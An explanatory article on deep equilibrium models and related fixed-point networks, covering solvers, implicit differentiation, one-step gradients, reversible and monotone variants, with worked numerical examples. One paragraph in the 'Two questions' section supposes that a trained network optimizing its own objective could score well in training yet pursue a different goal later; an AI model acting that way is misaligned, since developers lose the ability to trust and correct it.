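# Deep equilibrium models and other networks whose outputs are fixed points

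## What does it mean for a network's output to be a fixed point?

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network whose output is a fixed point, or equilibrium, which is a state that the network's own update rule leaves unchanged. Most neural networks pass their input through a set sequence of layers and output whatever the last layer produces. A DEQ instead has a single layer, or a small block of layers, and a numerical routine finds a state that the block maps to itself. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) introduced the design and tested it on language modelling, where it roughly matched layered networks of similar size. It ran more slowly but cut training memory by up to 88%.

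Networks whose outputs are fixed points existed before the term "deep equilibrium model". *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) traces the idea to networks that Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda described in 1987, which received the same input at every step and ran until they reached a fixed point. Early graph neural networks did the same on graphs, and the Universal Transformer later revived the practice of applying one block repeatedly.

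### From a stack of layers to a limit

In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer takes in a state (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. Kolter, in *Deep neural networks via monotone operators*, a set of slides from 2022, writes the step from one layer to the next as

zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ)

where σ is the nonlinear function and training sets the values of Wᵢ and bᵢ. The subscript on W matters, because it means that every layer has its own weights. A standard transformer, the usual architecture of language models, has this shape on a larger scale: each block has its own weights, and the computation visits it once. The designer picks the number of layers (101 in the image classifier ResNet-101), and every input goes through all of them.

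Two changes turn this stack into something that could have a fixed point. One is weight tying, which means using the same weights at every layer. The other is input injection, which means feeding the original input x in again at every layer instead of only at the bottom. Kolter's formula becomes

zᵢ₊₁ = σ(Wzᵢ + Ux + b)

where U is the matrix that brings the input in. The network is now one function applied over and over. That function is the update map, written f(z; x): it takes a state z and an input x and returns a new state.

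Weight tying restricts a network less than it might seem to. Bai and colleagues point out that a weight-tied network can reproduce any deep network at the same depth with only a linear increase in width. They were also encouraged by several weight-tied models of the time that performed about as well as the best untied ones.

Without input injection, the input enters only as the starting state, and its influence can disappear after enough passes. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) explains that the input is injected at every pass because the state can otherwise drift away from it. With injection, the fixed point itself depends on the input, as *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes.

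Now let the passes go on without end. In general the state might grow without bound, cycle, or settle. Bai and colleagues observed that certain weight-tied models tend to settle, with each extra layer changing the state less than the one before. If the states do approach some limit z*, and f is continuous, then the limit must satisfy

f(z*; x) = z*

A deep equilibrium model defines its output by this equation, but the definition doesn't specify how to find z*. Geng and Kolter (2023), who present a software library for such models in *TorchDEQ*, count this as one of the attractions, because it separates what the network computes from the solver, the routine that computes it.

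### A worked example

If the state z is a single number and the update map is f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, then with x = 1 each pass halves the state and adds one.

| Passes | State, starting from 0 | Distance to 2 | State, starting from 10 | Distance to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

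Both runs approach 2, which is a fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Each pass halves the distance to 2, because f(z; 1) − 2 = 0.5z − 1 = 0.5(z − 2). After ten passes, the run that began at 10 is within 0.008 of 2.

For any input x, solving z* = 0.5z* + x gives z* = 2x, so this network doubles its input although its update map contains no doubling. The example also shows why input injection is needed. If the map were 0.5z + 1 for every input, and the input only set the starting state, the iteration would always converge to 2 and the output would carry no information about the input.

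The fixed-point residual measures how far a state is from satisfying the equation. It is the size of f(z; x) − z, the change that one more pass would make, and it is zero exactly when z is a fixed point. Solvers can compute it without knowing where the fixed point is, so they use it to decide when to stop. However, the residual is different from the distance to the fixed point. In the example, it is always half that distance. Replacing 0.5 with 0.99 moves the fixed point from 2 to 100. At z = 0 the residual is 1 under either map, but the distance to the fixed point is 2 under the first and 100 under the second. A small residual may mean that the state has nearly settled, or only that the map moves the state slowly, so anyone who infers convergence from small changes in a network's late layers has to rule out slow movement.

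Plain iteration converges to a fixed point from a good enough starting guess if the spectral radius of the map's Jacobian at that point is below 1, as Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) explain in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each component of the new state responds to a small change in each component of the old one. For a state with one component, it is the slope of f, which is 0.5 here. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the Jacobian's eigenvalues, which are, roughly, the factors by which the matrix stretches the directions it does not turn.

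Changing the slope in the example shows what can go wrong, still with x = 1:

- With slope 2, the map 2z + 1 has a fixed point at −1, but iteration from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and never comes back.
- With slope −1, the map −z + 1 has a fixed point at 0.5, and iteration from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever.
- With slope 1, the map z + 1 has no fixed point at all.

When the slope is 2, the fixed point at −1 still exists, and a solver more powerful than plain iteration can find it. A deep equilibrium model with this update map would therefore output −1, while the output of an endlessly deep stack of the same layer would diverge. The common description of a DEQ as an infinitely deep network is accurate only where iteration converges.

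A contraction is a map that shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a constant factor. In symbols, there is a number c below 1 such that |f(z; x) − f(z′; x)| ≤ c|z − z′| for every pair of states z and z′. The example is a contraction with c = 0.5. The starting states 0 and 10 are 10 apart, and successive passes reduce the gap to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and plain iteration converges to it from any starting state.

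Contraction is a stronger property than a spectral radius below 1 at the fixed point, which ensures only that nearby states eventually converge and allows them to move away first. For example, the map from (a, b) to (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) has its fixed point at (0, 0) and both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but one pass sends (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), and only later passes bring it closer to (0, 0).

The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which the process reaches it. In the example, the basin of 2 is the whole number line. Basins can be much smaller. Repeated squaring, f(z) = z², has a fixed point at 0 that attracts only starting values strictly between −1 and 1. Starting values below −1 or above 1 grow forever.

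### Looped models and equilibrium models

Many current networks apply a weight-tied block to a state several times without requiring the state to settle. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) describes the common pattern. A first group of layers, the prelude, turns the input into an internal representation; a weight-tied block updates a state T times; and a last group, the coda, turns the state after the last update into an output. T may be constant, drawn at random during training, or chosen by a learned stopping rule.

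In the scalar example, a looped model that makes three passes outputs 1.75 if it starts from 0 and 3 if it starts from 10. An equilibrium model with the same update map outputs 2 from either start. In practice, its solver stops when the fixed-point residual is small or when it runs out of steps, so the actual output might be 1.99. An output of 1.75 would be off by 0.25 for the equilibrium model, but it is the right answer for the three-pass looped model started from 0, and more passes would change what that model computes. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad note that performance suffers when users run a looped model for a different number of passes than it had in training.

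The term "looped model" has a broad and a narrow sense. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) applies it to any architecture that reuses a learned operator within a single forward computation, and lists DEQs among the direct ancestors of looped transformers. In the narrower sense, a looped model reads out its last state whether or not that state has settled, which distinguishes it from a DEQ. *Loop the Loopies!* also allows the repeated block to take the number of the current pass as an input. Strictly speaking, such a block is a slightly different map on each pass, so there may be no single state that every pass leaves unchanged.

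Equilibrium models are not guaranteed to reach the same result from different starting points either. They do in the example because the map has only one fixed point. According to Kolter's slides, it can be hard to show that a learned nonlinear map has a fixed point, that it has only one, or that iteration is stable.

### Implicit layers

Fixed-point layers are one kind of implicit layer. An ordinary layer is explicit: its definition lists the steps from input to output. *Deep Implicit Layers*, a 2020 tutorial by Duvenaud, Kolter and Johnson, describes an implicit layer as one for which the designer instead specifies conditions that the output must satisfy. For example, "multiply x by two" is an explicit definition, while "return the z that equals 0.5z + x" is an implicit one that gives the same answer.

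There are three main kinds of implicit layer. In a fixed-point layer, the output z satisfies f(z; x) = z, where x is the input. Deep equilibrium models are the best-known case. In an optimization layer, the output is the solution of an optimization problem built into the network. In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) built layers that minimize a quadratic function subject to linear constraints, and the preceding layer can supply the coefficients. In a neural differential equation, a network gives the rate at which the state changes, and a differential equation solver computes the final state. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) introduced these in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*.

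A neural differential equation and a fixed-point layer both involve a state that evolves under a learned rule, but the output of a neural differential equation need not be a fixed point. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives the neural differential equation from a residual network, in which each layer adds an increment to the state. When the increments become continuous, the state follows a curve s(t) that starts at the input. The output is s(T), the state at a chosen final time T, when it may still be changing.

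In the scalar example, suppose the state changes at the rate x − 0.5z, which is the change that one pass of the update map would make. With x = 1 and a start at 0, the state at time 1 is about 0.79 and still rising at about 0.61 per unit of time, so a layer with final time 1 outputs 0.79. With a very late final time, the output would be close to the flow's resting state, 2, but the layer's definition doesn't involve that state. The solver therefore has to trace the curve accurately to its endpoint, whereas a DEQ's solver may reach the fixed point by any route. On the other hand, Kolter notes that a standard theorem guarantees that the differential equation has exactly one solution.

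### Two questions

Every feedforward network computes a fixed point in a trivial sense. Kolter shows this to prove what DEQs can represent, not to recommend a way of building them. For a network with three layers, the construction joins the three hidden states into one long state. The update map applies all three layers at once, each to the part of the long state that holds its usual input. This map leaves the long state unchanged exactly when every part holds the value the ordinary computation would produce, and iteration reaches that state in three passes from any start. Because the construction works for any feedforward network, it doesn't distinguish one network from another. A more informative question is whether successive layers of an ordinary network, which wasn't designed to settle, approach a state that further layers would barely change.

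A network built to converge to a fixed point may not be optimizing anything in the literal sense. In the scalar example, the fixed point 2x is also the value of z that minimizes ¼z² − xz, and each pass of the update map lowers that function until the state reaches the fixed point. Nobody designed the map to minimize this function, and a learned map on thousands of dimensions may have no such function. Even if it has one, lowering a function step by step may differ from searching among options for a good one. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, care whether a trained network is itself optimizing because its objective could then differ from the one that training rewarded. Such a network might score well throughout training and still pursue a different objective once its circumstances change.

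## How does a deep equilibrium model compute its output and learn?

Bai and colleagues train a deep equilibrium model with two separate calculations. A solver finds the fixed point of the model's update map, and then a formula that depends only on that point gives the gradient, the list of derivatives that determines how training changes each weight. Training therefore doesn't need backpropagation, the usual method, to work backwards through the solver's recorded steps, which may number in the dozens and look nothing like layers.

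### The forward pass

Let g(z) = f(z; x) − z. A fixed point of f is a root of g, meaning a state where g is zero, so any root-finding routine can act as the solver. Plain iteration is one option. Newton's method usually takes fewer steps, because it approximates g near the current state by a linear function and jumps to the place where that approximation is zero:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ − B g(zᵢ)

Here B is the inverse of the Jacobian of g at zᵢ. In a language model, B is far too large to compute at every step, because the state contains a vector for every position in the text and the solver solves for the equilibrium of the whole passage at once. With 150 positions and 500 numbers per position, the state would have 75,000 components and the Jacobian more than 5 billion entries.

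Bai and colleagues therefore used Broyden's method, which never computes the Jacobian. It starts with a crude guess, B = −I (where I is the identity matrix), and corrects B after each step by comparing the change in the state with the change in g. Each correction can be stored as a pair of vectors.

In the scalar example f(z; x) = 0.5z + x with x = 1, Broyden's method starts with B = −1, so its first step is the same as plain iteration and moves the state from 0 to 1. Over that step g falls from 1 to 0.5, so the method estimates the slope of g as −0.5 and sets B to −2. The second step moves the state to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is the fixed point, while two steps of plain iteration would only reach 1.5. On the map 2z + 1, where plain iteration diverges, Broyden's method goes from 0 to 1 and then to the fixed point at −1. It needs only two steps here because both maps are straight lines. A learned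 map is curved, so the slope estimate is always somewhat out of date, and the method can fail.

The solver starts from z = 0, and the designer sets the iteration limit and the tolerance, which is the fixed-point residual at which the solver stops. For passages of 150 words, Bai and colleagues used a tolerance equivalent to about 0.00012 in training and 0.12 in testing. Such precision was mostly unnecessary, since a tolerance just under 0.1, or a limit of 30 iterations on passages of 75 words, was enough for competitive results. However, accuracy collapsed when the tolerance was much looser.

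The DEQ-Transformer by Bai and colleagues uses a single transformer block as its update map. The block mixes information between positions, processes each position separately, and rescales the result, which keeps the state from growing without bound. They also proved that feeding one DEQ into another adds no expressive power, since a single DEQ can hold both states side by side and solve for them together.

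Many later models use Anderson acceleration instead of Broyden's method. This solver keeps the last few states and computes weights, summing to one, that bring the weighted sum of their g values as close to zero as possible. The next state is the sum of the outputs of f at those states, with the same weights. In the example, the states 0 and 1 have g values of 1 and 0.5. The weights −1 and 2 make the weighted sum of these values zero, and the next state is −1 × f(0) + 2 × f(1) = −1 + 3 = 2.

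McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, say Anderson acceleration is popular because it takes less computation and performs better. Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues (2021), in *JFB*, cite a report by Gilton, Ongie and Willett that it found fixed points faster than plain iteration or Broyden's method. Ageev, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFlow*, use it in a robot-control model that solves for four successive intermediate actions jointly.

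### Differentiating the fixed-point equation

A change in a weight θ moves the fixed point in two ways. It changes what f does to any given state, and it also changes the state that f acts on. Differentiating both sides of z* = f(z*; x) with respect to θ gives one term for each effect:

dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + J dz*/dθ

where J is the Jacobian of f at z*. The unknown derivative appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives (I − J) dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ, and therefore

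dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

Multiplying by ∂L/∂z*, the derivative of the training loss L with respect to the output, gives the gradient used for training. This technique is called implicit differentiation.

The right-hand side is evaluated at z* and doesn't involve the solver's earlier states, so the formula gives the same answer whether z* came from Broyden's method, plain iteration or a guess. Training therefore has to store only the fixed point, the input and the weights. In an ordinary network, backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every layer, so memory use grows with depth.

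The derivation relies on the implicit function theorem, which requires f to be continuously differentiable and I − J to be invertible. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad show that I − J is invertible if f is a contraction in a region around the fixed point.

We can check the formula on the scalar example, where the map is f = wz + x with w = 0.5 and x = 1. The fixed point is z* = x/(1 − w) = 2, and differentiating this directly with respect to w gives x/(1 − w)² = 4. In the implicit formula, J = w = 0.5 and ∂f/∂w = z* = 2, so the derivative is again 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the fixed point from 2 to about 2.041, which is roughly 4 times the change in w.

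In a large model, inverting I − J directly is out of the question. Instead, the backward pass solves for a vector v that satisfies

vᵀ = vᵀJ + ∂L/∂z*

and then multiplies vᵀ by ∂f/∂θ. As Geng and Kolter point out, this is another fixed-point equation, so the same solvers apply. It is also linear, which makes it easier than the forward problem, and each step costs about as much as backpropagating once through the block.

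Suppose the desired output in the example is 3 and the loss is ½(z* − 3)². At z* = 2, the derivative of the loss with respect to z* is −1. The backward equation is v = 0.5v − 1, so v = −2. Multiplying v by ∂f/∂w = 2 gives a gradient of −4 for w. Training moves weights against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.01 it raises w from 0.5 to 0.54, and the output rises from 2 to about 2.17.

### The one-step gradient

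The backward equation still takes many steps to solve. A common shortcut is to find the fixed point without recording anything, apply f once more with recording on, and backpropagate through that single application. This replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I. In the example, it gives a derivative of 2 instead of 4.

The missing half is feedback. When w rises slightly, the direct effect on the next state is 2 per unit of w. That change then passes through the map again and adds 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the total is 4. In general, when the spectral radius of J is below 1,

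(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

This is the Neumann series, and the one-step gradient keeps only its first term. In the example, recording the last two passes would give 3, and recording the last three would give 3.5.

In one dimension, with J between −1 and 1, the shortcut changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so training still moves the weight in the right direction. In many dimensions, it shrinks some components of the gradient more than others, so the gradient can point in a different direction. Wu Fung and colleagues proved that a small step along the shortcut's direction still lowers the loss if f is a contraction and its derivatives with respect to the weights are sufficiently well conditioned. Training worked in their experiments even though they didn't enforce the conditioning requirement.

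If the layer is not a contraction, the one-step gradient can even have the wrong sign. For example, when f(z) = wz + x with w = 2 and x = 1, the fixed point is −1 and its true derivative with respect to w is 1, but the one-step gradient is −1. The one-step gradient is therefore a poor choice for a model that relies on Broyden's method to reach a fixed point that plain iteration moves away from.

*One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter, 2023) bounds the error of the one-step gradient. If each pass multiplies distances by at most ρ < 1, and the derivative of one pass with respect to the weights is at most L in size (here L is not the loss), the error at the fixed point is at most ρL/(1 − ρ). In the example, this bound is 0.5 × 2/0.5 = 2, which equals the observed gap. The shortcut is accurate when the map contracts strongly, but with w = 0.9 the map contracts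 slowly, and the one-step gradient is 10 when the true derivative is 100. Running the solver for longer doesn't help, because this part of the error remains even at the exact fixed point.

The shortcut is appealing because it is fast and simple. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Wu Fung and colleagues needed 147 seconds per pass through the training data with the shortcut and 531 seconds with an iterative linear solve. The shortcut also gave higher accuracy, 93.7% against 87.9%, but the networks differed in other ways. The linear solve failed to converge with a normalization step, so they removed that step from the networks trained with the solve, and they didn't tune those networks' settings.

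Some later models record more than one pass. *Fixed Point Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an image generator trained by running several passes without recording and then a random number with recording. In its experiments, this method outperformed the one-step gradient. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) uses the same method, partly because the random number of passes exposes the model to different depths during training.

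The shortcut carries a further risk when a model hasn't reached a fixed point. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a puzzle-solving network of the same name, with one module that updates often and another that updates less often. The researchers trained it with the one-step gradient, citing the theory of deep equilibrium models as justification. That argument holds only if the state has settled and J is small enough to ignore. J isn't necessarily small when the state has settled. In the scalar example, the one-step gradient is off by half even at the fixed point.

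In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) doubted that the state had settled. The model evaluates its modules only six times in a forward pass and backpropagates through the last two. The fixed-point residuals stayed well above zero even in a longer run that Wang and colleagues had published as evidence of convergence. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also found violations of the fixed-point assumption in experiments on the model.

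Jolicoeur-Martineau then trained a smaller network of her own, the Tiny Recursive Model. It solved 56.5% of a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles when trained with the one-step gradient, and 87.4% when backpropagation covered a full cycle of seven evaluations. The longer gradient is still incomplete because earlier cycles aren't recorded. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the one-step gradient's lower score comes from unsettled states and how much from ignoring J. But the gap is large enough that a designer who uses the one-step gradient should at least compare it with a longer one.

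### The 2019 language experiments

Bai and colleagues tested their method on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. Lower is better. They compared DEQs with two kinds of layered network: Transformer-XL, a transformer that can also draw on earlier passages, and TrellisNet, a weight-tied convolutional network. The table below groups models of similar size.

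| Model | Perplexity | Training memory |
|---|---|---|
| DEQ-Transformer, medium | 24.2 | 2.7GB |
| Transformer-XL, medium, 16 layers | 24.3 | 8.5GB |
| DEQ-TrellisNet | 29.0 | 3.3GB |
| TrellisNet, 70 layers | 29.2 | 24.7GB |
| TrellisNet, 70 layers, with checkpointing | 29.2 | 5.2GB |
| DEQ-Transformer, small | 32.4 | 1.1GB |
| Transformer-XL, small, weight-tied, 16 layers | 34.9 | 6.8GB |

The memory figures exclude word embeddings, the table of vectors that represent the vocabulary. Layered networks can save memory with checkpointing, a standard method that stores only some of the intermediate states during training and recomputes the others when needed. Checkpointing closes most of the gap for TrellisNet, so the fairest comparison there is 3.3GB for the equilibrium model against 5.2GB for the checkpointed network.

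At medium size, the perplexities are nearly equal. The small DEQ-Transformer did clearly better than a weight-tied network with 16 layers. A much larger Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters, had already reached a perplexity of 18.7. Bai and colleagues didn't train a DEQ of that size, so their results don't show how equilibrium models compare at larger scales.

Training the DEQ-Transformer took 2.82 times as long as training an 18-layer transformer, and inference (running the trained model) took 1.76 times as long. The amount of computation also grew during training, because the solver took more and more iterations to reach the tolerance. Bai and colleagues suggested that training makes the Jacobian larger, which makes the fixed point harder to find. In the scalar example, plain iteration takes 7 passes to cut the distance to the fixed point by a factor of 100 when w = 0.5, and 44 when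 w = 0.9.

Normalizing the weights helped by slowing the growth in iterations. It also helped to start training from the weights of a shallow network that applied the same block only twice. The backward solve needed far fewer iterations than the forward one throughout.

### Recurrent backpropagation

The gradient formula was more than thirty years old by then. Almeida and Pineda had found it independently in 1987, as Liao, Xiong and colleagues (2018) recount in *Reviving and Improving Recurrent Back-Propagation*. In their method, recurrent backpropagation, the network first settles at its fixed point, then a second iteration solves the same equation for v, and the result gives the gradient. *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) describes this second phase as a fixed-point iteration in a linearized copy of the network. It calls this a drawback for a theory of the brain, because the brain would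 need different machinery for the two phases.

Researchers first used recurrent backpropagation to train associative memories, networks that recover a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. They tried to make each stored pattern a fixed point of the network. Later researchers applied the method to graph neural networks. Liao and colleagues say it was long neglected because of its strong assumptions, since it applies only to networks that settle to a fixed point. Most researchers instead trained recurrent networks with truncated backpropagation through time, which records only the last few steps.

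Liao and colleagues proved that if the last K states of a network all equal the fixed point, truncated backpropagation over K steps gives the same gradient as cutting off the Neumann series after the corresponding term. Truncated backpropagation therefore approximates recurrent backpropagation in a settled network. They also found that the original iteration for v could fail to converge in a reasonable number of steps, and that summing the Neumann series was more stable.

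Bai and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work. They added the use of an equilibrium as a general replacement for depth, applied it inside modern architectures such as the transformer, and ran it at a larger scale than the small experiments that came before.

### Exact gradients without full convergence

Implicit differentiation gives the exact gradient of the exact fixed point, but a solver stops a little short of that point. In the scalar example, plain iteration that starts from 0 and stops after four passes reaches 1.875.

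| Method | Derivative with respect to w after four passes | At the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through every pass | 2.75 | 4 |
| Implicit differentiation | 3.75 | 4 |
| One-step gradient | 1.75 | 2 |

The four-pass output is 1 + w + w² + w³, and its derivative at w = 0.5 is 2.75. Implicit differentiation gives 3.75, which is close to the derivative of the fixed point but wrong for the four passes that ran. McCallum and colleagues attribute the unstable training of many DEQs to this kind of mismatch. The usual remedies are more solver steps, which take more time, or a penalty that keeps the Jacobian small.

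Backpropagating through every pass removes the mismatch but normally requires storing every state. The reversible DEQ of McCallum and colleagues avoids the storage by using a solver that can run backwards. It keeps two copies of the state, y and z, and updates them in turn:

yₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)yₙ + βf(zₙ; x)

zₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)zₙ + βf(yₙ₊₁; x)

The number β sets how far each update moves. Solving the second equation for zₙ and then the first for yₙ recovers the old pair from the new one. With β = 0.5 and both copies at 0 in the scalar example, one step gives y = 0.5 and z = 0.625. Going backwards, the old z is (0.625 − 0.5 × 1.25)/0.5 = 0, and the old y follows in the same way. The backward pass can therefore recompute each state just before using it, so memory use stays constant however many steps the solver takes. The gradient is exact for those steps, apart from rounding. If f is a contraction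 and β is not too large, both copies converge to its fixed point.

On WikiText-103, a reversible DEQ with 94 million parameters reached a perplexity of 23.4 with 8 evaluations of the update map. McCallum and colleagues list the original DEQ-Transformer at 24.0 with 30 evaluations, and an 18-layer Transformer-XL at 24.1. The reversible model scored 27.3 with 2 evaluations and barely improved with more than 12 evaluations. On CIFAR-10, a version with 5 million parameters matched the 93.8% accuracy of a ResNet-101 with 40 million.

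McCallum and colleagues suspect that the exact gradient explains most of the improvement. This is plausible, but they tested it by varying the number of evaluations, and the comparison with older DEQs changes both the solver and the gradient. Training the same reversible solver with implicit differentiation would test this more directly.

Running the solver backwards requires dividing by 1 − β, which amplifies rounding errors, so the additions and subtractions need 64-bit precision. Even with this method, the model can be slower than a comparable layered network.

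Other recent work keeps the implicit gradient but computes it differently. Ageev and colleagues solve the backward equation directly, which is practical because their state is small. They caution that finite solver tolerances and numerical safeguards can alter the gradient. Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, avoid the backward equation. They let a network settle, nudge its output towards the correct answer, let it settle again, and estimate the gradient from the difference between the two resting states. Each unit uses information only from its neighbours, which could suit specialized hardware. On WikiText-103, the method matched a DEQ of the same size.

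Both of these approaches still depend on the network coming close to a fixed point. Reversible training doesn't, because its gradient is as exact for 4 steps as for 400. A reversible DEQ that stops early is in effect a looped model trained for the number of passes it makes, so its output may not be a fixed point even though it is called a DEQ. The only way to tell is to measure the fixed-point residual.

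## When is there exactly one fixed point, and does the starting state matter?

The equation that defines a deep equilibrium model may have no solution, one solution or several. If it has none, the solver runs to its step limit and returns a state that isn't a fixed point. If it has several, the result can depend on where the solver started. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, pointed out that the output of an ordinary DEQ may therefore be ill-defined. Some researchers constrain the update map so that it has exactly one fixed point. Others leave it unconstrained, encourage stability during training, and check how the trained model behaves.

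### A map with two stable fixed points

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. The update map f(z) = tanh(2z) has three fixed points, at 0 and at roughly −0.96 and 0.96. At 0 the slope of the map is 2, so plain iteration moves away from that point. Starting at 0.01, the state goes to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and reaches 0.95 after nine passes. At the outer fixed points the slope is only about 0.17, so nearby states converge quickly. Iteration converges to 0.96 from any positive start and to −0.96 from any negative start, and stays at 0 only if it starts exactly there.

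Different solvers can reach different fixed points from the same starting state. Starting at 0.3, Newton's method moves to −0.26, 0.14, and −0.02 before converging to 0, while plain iteration converges to 0.96.

The number of fixed points can also depend on the input. For the map tanh(2z + x) with x = 0.1, the boundary between the two basins lies near z = −0.1, so plain iteration from z = 0 converges to about 0.97, whereas it converges to about −0.97 when x = −0.1. When x is above about 0.53, only the positive fixed point remains, and iteration converges to it from every starting state.

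A DEQ that always starts from 0 and uses the same solver gives repeatable outputs, but a small change in the input can make them jump. In this example, changing x from −0.01 to 0.01 moves the output from −0.96 to 0.96. Implicit differentiation doesn't capture this jump, because it describes only how a single fixed point moves as x changes.

A fixed point can also disappear as the weights change. The linear map wz + ux has a fixed point at ux/(1 − w), but when w = 1 it has none unless ux is zero. In *Gradient flow for deep equilibrium single-index models*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) proved that w never reaches 1 during training if the target is also linear and the training steps are infinitely small. Under these conditions, u² + (w − 1)² stays constant, so if w approached 1, u would stay away from zero, and the output and the loss would grow without limit. Training of this kind never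 raises the loss, so w can't reach 1. This helps explain why simple DEQs don't break down, but the result doesn't extend to large nonlinear models.

### Contraction

One way to guarantee a single fixed point is to make the update map a contraction. The map σ(Wz + Ux + b), where the slope of σ is between 0 and 1, is a contraction if W shrinks every vector by at least some constant factor.

Requiring the map to be a contraction doesn't, in principle, reduce expressive power, because a map that ignores its state is a contraction and can be any function of the input. But such a map has to compute the whole function in a single pass. A strong contraction quickly erases the effect of earlier passes, so repetition adds little. Bai and colleagues warned in 2021 that requiring contraction might significantly limit what a model can represent.

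Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, measured this effect on a multiscale DEQ, an image model that brings several resolutions of an image to equilibrium together. They controlled its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the update map can stretch the distance between two states. A contraction has a Lipschitz constant below 1. The constant for a sequence of operations is at most the product of their individual constants, so they modified each operation in the block. For example, the original model normalizes groups of values by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation can magnify differences several hundred times, so they kept only the subtraction. They also capped the convolution weights and replaced some sums with weighted averages.

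The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Every model has about 10 million parameters, and L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

| Model | Accuracy | Solver steps in testing | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multiscale DEQ | 93.2% | 18.0 | 1× |
| With Jacobian regularization | 91.9% | 7.0 (the limit set) | 2.2× |
| L = 14.43 | 93.7% | 15.5 | 1.3× |
| L = 1.0 | 91.4% | 4.8 | 3.3× |
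| L = 0.03 | 90.5% | 2.0 | 4.75× |

The most accurate model has no guarantee at all, and only the last model is certain to be a contraction. Two passes through the last model shrink the gap between any two starting states to less than a thousandth of its original size, so it behaves much like a network that applies its block twice.

The calculated bound was also a poor guide to how quickly the solver converged. When Sato and Iiduka removed the cap on convolution weights from the L = 1.0 model, the solver needed 3.7 steps instead of 4.8, and accuracy rose by half a point.

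### Monotone operator networks

Some maps have exactly one fixed point without being contractions. For example, f(z) = −3z + 1 has its only fixed point at z = 0.25, because f(z) − z = −4z + 1 falls steadily as z rises and so crosses zero exactly once. Plain iteration from 0 still diverges, giving 1, −2, 7, −20 and so on.

Winston and Kolter used a version of this idea for many dimensions. For the map σ(Wz + Ux + b), they require a number m above zero such that

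vᵀWv ≤ (1 − m)|v|² for every vector v

This condition makes I − W strongly monotone. In one dimension, it requires w to be at most 1 − m, so w can be −3 or −300 but can't reach 1. It therefore allows tanh(0.9z) but not tanh(2z). The condition also restricts σ, but only mildly. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) showed in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* that when σ acts on each component separately, its slope only has to stay between 0 and 1. Common functions such as tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meet this requirement.

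According to Kolter, the most common random initializations satisfy the condition on W, but training soon breaks it. Winston and Kolter therefore never train W directly. They compute it from two other matrices, A and B:

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

The term AᵀA can only lower vᵀWv, and the contributions of B and Bᵀ cancel, so the condition holds whatever values training gives to A and B. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) describes this formula as a way to build in a chosen margin m. With this margin, the fixed point remains unique despite errors in W, such as those from rounding the weights to save memory, as long as the error stretches no vector by a factor of m or more.

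Plain iteration may still diverge on such a network, so finding the fixed point requires a suitable solver. One option is damped iteration, which moves only part of the way to the new state at each step. For the map −3z + 1, starting at 0 with a step of 0.2 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, which approach the fixed point at 0.25. Winston and Kolter mostly used Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which usually takes fewer steps. It requires inverting a matrix that involves W, and their way of doing this for convolutions makes each step two to three times slower than an ordinary convolution.

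The solver mattered as much as the guarantee of a unique fixed point. When Winston and Kolter used Broyden's method on networks of the same structure, training diverged within the first few epochs, even with 300 solver steps allowed. This happened even when the weights satisfied the monotone condition, which ensures a unique fixed point.

With the right solver, a monotone network with 172,000 parameters reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.3% for a neural differential equation of the same size. A monotone network with a million parameters reached 89.0% with data augmentation. The number of solver steps still grew during training. Kolter says monotone networks perform worse in practice than ordinary DEQs and considers them useful mainly for theory.

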